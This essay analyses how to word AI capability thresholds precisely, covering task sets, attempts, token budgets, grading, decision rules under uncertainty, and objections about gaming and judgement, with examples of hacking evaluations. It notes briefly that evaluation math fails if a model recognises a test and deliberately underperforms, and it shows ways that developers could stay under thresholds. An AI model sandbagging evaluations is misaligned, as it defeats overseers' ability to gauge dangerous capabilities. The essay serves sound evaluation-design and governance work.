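*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making a threshold so specific that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Meeting this standard takes at least nine decisions, whether for a threshold or a forecast question. The example wording below is for a threshold on hacking ability.

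| Item | Example wording | Case where this point caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 100 unpublished tasks, which an outside body writes, audits and keeps | FrontierMath, which OpenAI owned and which contained errors |
| Model version | The strongest version in use inside the company | Two different systems called o3 |
| Elicitation budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt, with a named scaffold | OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores |
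| Attempts | Four per task; one success is enough | The 2025 olympiad |
| Human help | None once the test starts; the company keeps all prompts | OpenAI's answers to First Proof |
| Grader | An automatic test, plus two specialists who don't know which system they are grading | OpenAI's choice of its own olympiad graders |
| Access for outsiders | A named evaluator may rerun the test and publish the score | AlphaChip |
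| Decision under doubt | The company applies the safeguards until an outside panel rules | Anthropic's estimate of just under 2 |
| Date | Test within 30 days of the end of training, under the wording then in force | The "end of 2025" in Christiano's bet |

The date matters because the wording can change. Four new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between April and July 2026. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is necessary, but readers need to know which version a company applied to which model.

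*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cyberattack threshold that already settles several of these items. The model attempts a 32-step attack to break into a simulated company network. The evaluators fix the scaffold, a budget of 100 million tokens and the number of trials in advance. A model reaches the threshold if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. The paper fixes the budget because earlier tests found gains of up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, a company can stay under it by giving the model few tokens in testing.

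However, one lucky trial can still decide the verdict under the statistical rule that Anterola and colleagues use to prevent this. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with their method it is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. It would be better to require the lower end to exceed a minimum rate. If that rate were 1%, a model would need two successes in ten trials. The number of trials also matters, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten trials 60% of the time.

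Forecast questions need the same items but a different default for doubtful cases. A forecaster loses as much from a wrong "yes" as from a wrong "no", so the fairest default is the answer the evidence makes more likely. A safety threshold should lean towards "yes", because there a wrong "no" does more harm than a wrong "yes".

### A worked example

Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model "solves half the tasks" in a set of hacking exercises. Its new model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any single attempt, and the attempts are independent.

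| Rule for attempts | Share of tasks solved | Threshold reached? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | No | Nothing extra before release |
| Three attempts; a perfect judge picks the best | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% | No | Nothing extra before release |
| Four attempts; a perfect judge picks the best | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% | Yes | Add the safeguards first |
| Four attempts; all must succeed | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% | No | Nothing extra before release |

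Whether the same model is subject to safeguards therefore depends on how many attempts it gets at each task, which the phrase "solves half the tasks" doesn't specify. A company could avoid the safeguards by choosing the one-attempt rule and still report its score truthfully.

The right rule depends on what people fear the model will be used for. A hacker can easily try again and can tell with near certainty whether they got in, so even four attempts may be too few for that threat. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may lose weeks on each failure and be unable to tell a good recipe from a bad one, so the score on a single attempt is more relevant. The strictest rule, which allows no failures, suits questions about reliability, such as whether a company could leave a model to run a power station unsupervised.

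Chance can also decide the result when a model is near the threshold. With four attempts and 100 tasks, this model would still score below half about 3% of the time. With only 20 tasks, that rises to about 15%, so the company could escape its duties by chance.

### The cost of each error

If a company wrongly announces that its model has won a contest, it loses credibility. If it wrongly decides that a model has reached a safety threshold, it delays a release or pays for protection it didn't need. If it wrongly decides that the model hasn't reached the threshold, it may give anyone with an account access to a dangerous ability, and it may be unable to undo the damage.

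Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this asymmetry into a decision rule. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous, and suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. Delay is then the better choice whenever

P > 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 100, the company should hold the model back when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. Anthropic's August estimate of just under 2 implied that the chance of having crossed its threshold was not far below 50%. If the safeguards are worth having above the threshold, a chance that high would justify applying them even if L were much smaller.

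Kaur also shows how much evidence a reassuring test must provide. Starting from even odds, with L at 100, the test has to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 90% of the time and a safe one passes it 10% of the time. Each failure then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, so three independent failures are enough. Rare harms are much harder to rule out with a list of prompts. If a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, the same reduction takes 9,204 prompts without a bad answer. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

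The 90% figure needs evidence. Kaur proposes running the test on a model already known to have the ability, which companies seldom report doing. The calculation also fails if a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

Nobody has measured L, and people will disagree about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some may tolerate needless audits more readily than missed dangers, and others the reverse. A needless "yes" can also do harm, because delaying a model that finds software flaws delays the people who would use it to fix them. But a company can usually end a delay when it has better evidence. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. If the pause proves overcautious, Anthropic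 can release the models later.

### Objections to precise thresholds

A precise threshold is easier to game, and the one Anterola and colleagues propose for AI research shows how. A company reaches it if its models improve at least five times as fast as a fixed past trend for at least three months. The rate of improvement is the rise in a benchmark index divided by the time between releases. Claude Mythos Preview gained 16 points in 134 days, about 2.7 times the past trend and well short of the threshold.

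But the company chooses the release date, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose its next model gains 25 points in 100 days, or 5.6 times the old pace. If the company waits another 20 days to release it, the pace drops to 4.6 times the old one, and the model no longer reaches the threshold. Dating models from the end of training would prevent this, though outsiders would need access to the company's records to confirm the date.

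The factor of five has a different weakness, which is that it may trigger safeguards too late. It comes from OpenAI's framework, and Anterola and colleagues chose it because it was the least demanding wording that all three leading companies had in effect already accepted. A common minimum does make the companies easier to compare.

Precise thresholds also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known hacking benchmark because leading models already scored about 93% on it. A test can become useless while the policy that names it is still in force. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects companies to keep reassessing their thresholds as AI and the society around it change. Giving each threshold an expiry date would force companies to reassess it. Testing a few older models on the replacement would then show whether the new threshold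 was easier or harder to reach than the old one.

Updating the baseline is riskier than updating the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that moving baselines can allow "risk creep". If a company accepts any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this, but the Forum notes that a fixed baseline could also hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

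A more basic problem is that a threshold can be precise about the wrong thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with aviation. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, a stand-in for risk that often ignores outside factors, such as who wants to attack whom. This is a good reason to explain in the policy which harm each test is meant to predict, but a weaker reason to abandon tests of ability, because nobody yet has accident statistics for AI like those aviation regulators can use.

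### Objections to judgement

If a threshold's wording leaves room for judgement, whoever applies it can stretch or narrow its meaning. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a model that can "significantly help" skilled groups develop them. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that "many models already" gave significant help if the words were taken literally. The company still decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached the threshold, because "a very literal reading" didn't match the risks the policy was about. It said it would probably revise the text.

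Anthropic may well be right that the literal wording covers too much, since a good textbook also gives significant help. But Anthropic would have had to bear the duties, and it set the literal wording aside after testing the model. An outside panel could have made the same decision with more credibility.

A company can also postpone setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present" for some abilities. Anthropic's policy treated cyberattacks this way until February 2026, when the company dropped the category without setting a threshold. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten trials, and OpenAI added safeguards because it rated the model "High" under its framework. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed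 the attack in six of ten trials, but Anthropic's policy required nothing in response.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and they were never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

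### Tests, panels and precaution together

Fixed tests take little effort to repeat and their results are hard to dispute, but they become too easy and can miss abilities that nobody thought to include. Expert panels can judge unfamiliar work, as First Proof's referees did when they noticed that systems had followed a recent paper too closely. But panels are slow, and their verdict depends on who chooses the members. It helps if the judges don't know whose work they are assessing, though that is impossible when the question is about one company's overall rate of progress.

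A precautionary trigger requires safeguards whenever a company can't rule out the danger. Anthropic used one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk that year without "definitive evidence". This kind of trigger protects best against wrongly deciding that a model hasn't reached a threshold. But as models improve, companies can no longer rule out the danger, so every new model triggers the safeguards. The trigger then no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and companies are tempted to make the safeguards lighter. Anthropic's current policy avoids this problem by requiring the company to determine that a threshold "is met", but this makes it more likely that the company will miss a model that has reached one.

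No design has won general acceptance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative set of thresholds and recommends combining several types of evaluation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sensible order for doing so:

1. Compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If it is clearly weaker, there may be no need for further tests.
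2. Otherwise, test whether it can overcome the main obstacles to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills.
3. If no clear obstacle remains, simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps.

The three approaches can also be combined if a threshold has two cutoffs instead of one. In the hacking example, a score below 40% could count as "no" and a score above 65% as "yes". For a score in between, the company would apply the safeguards at once, and a panel appointed by an outside body would have 60 days to decide whether they should stay. The panel would have to consider only the cases that the fixed test didn't settle.

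With four attempts, the model in the example scores 59% and goes to the panel, with safeguards in place in the meantime. With one attempt, it scores 20% and the company can release it immediately. Adding a second line therefore doesn't correct a badly chosen number of attempts.
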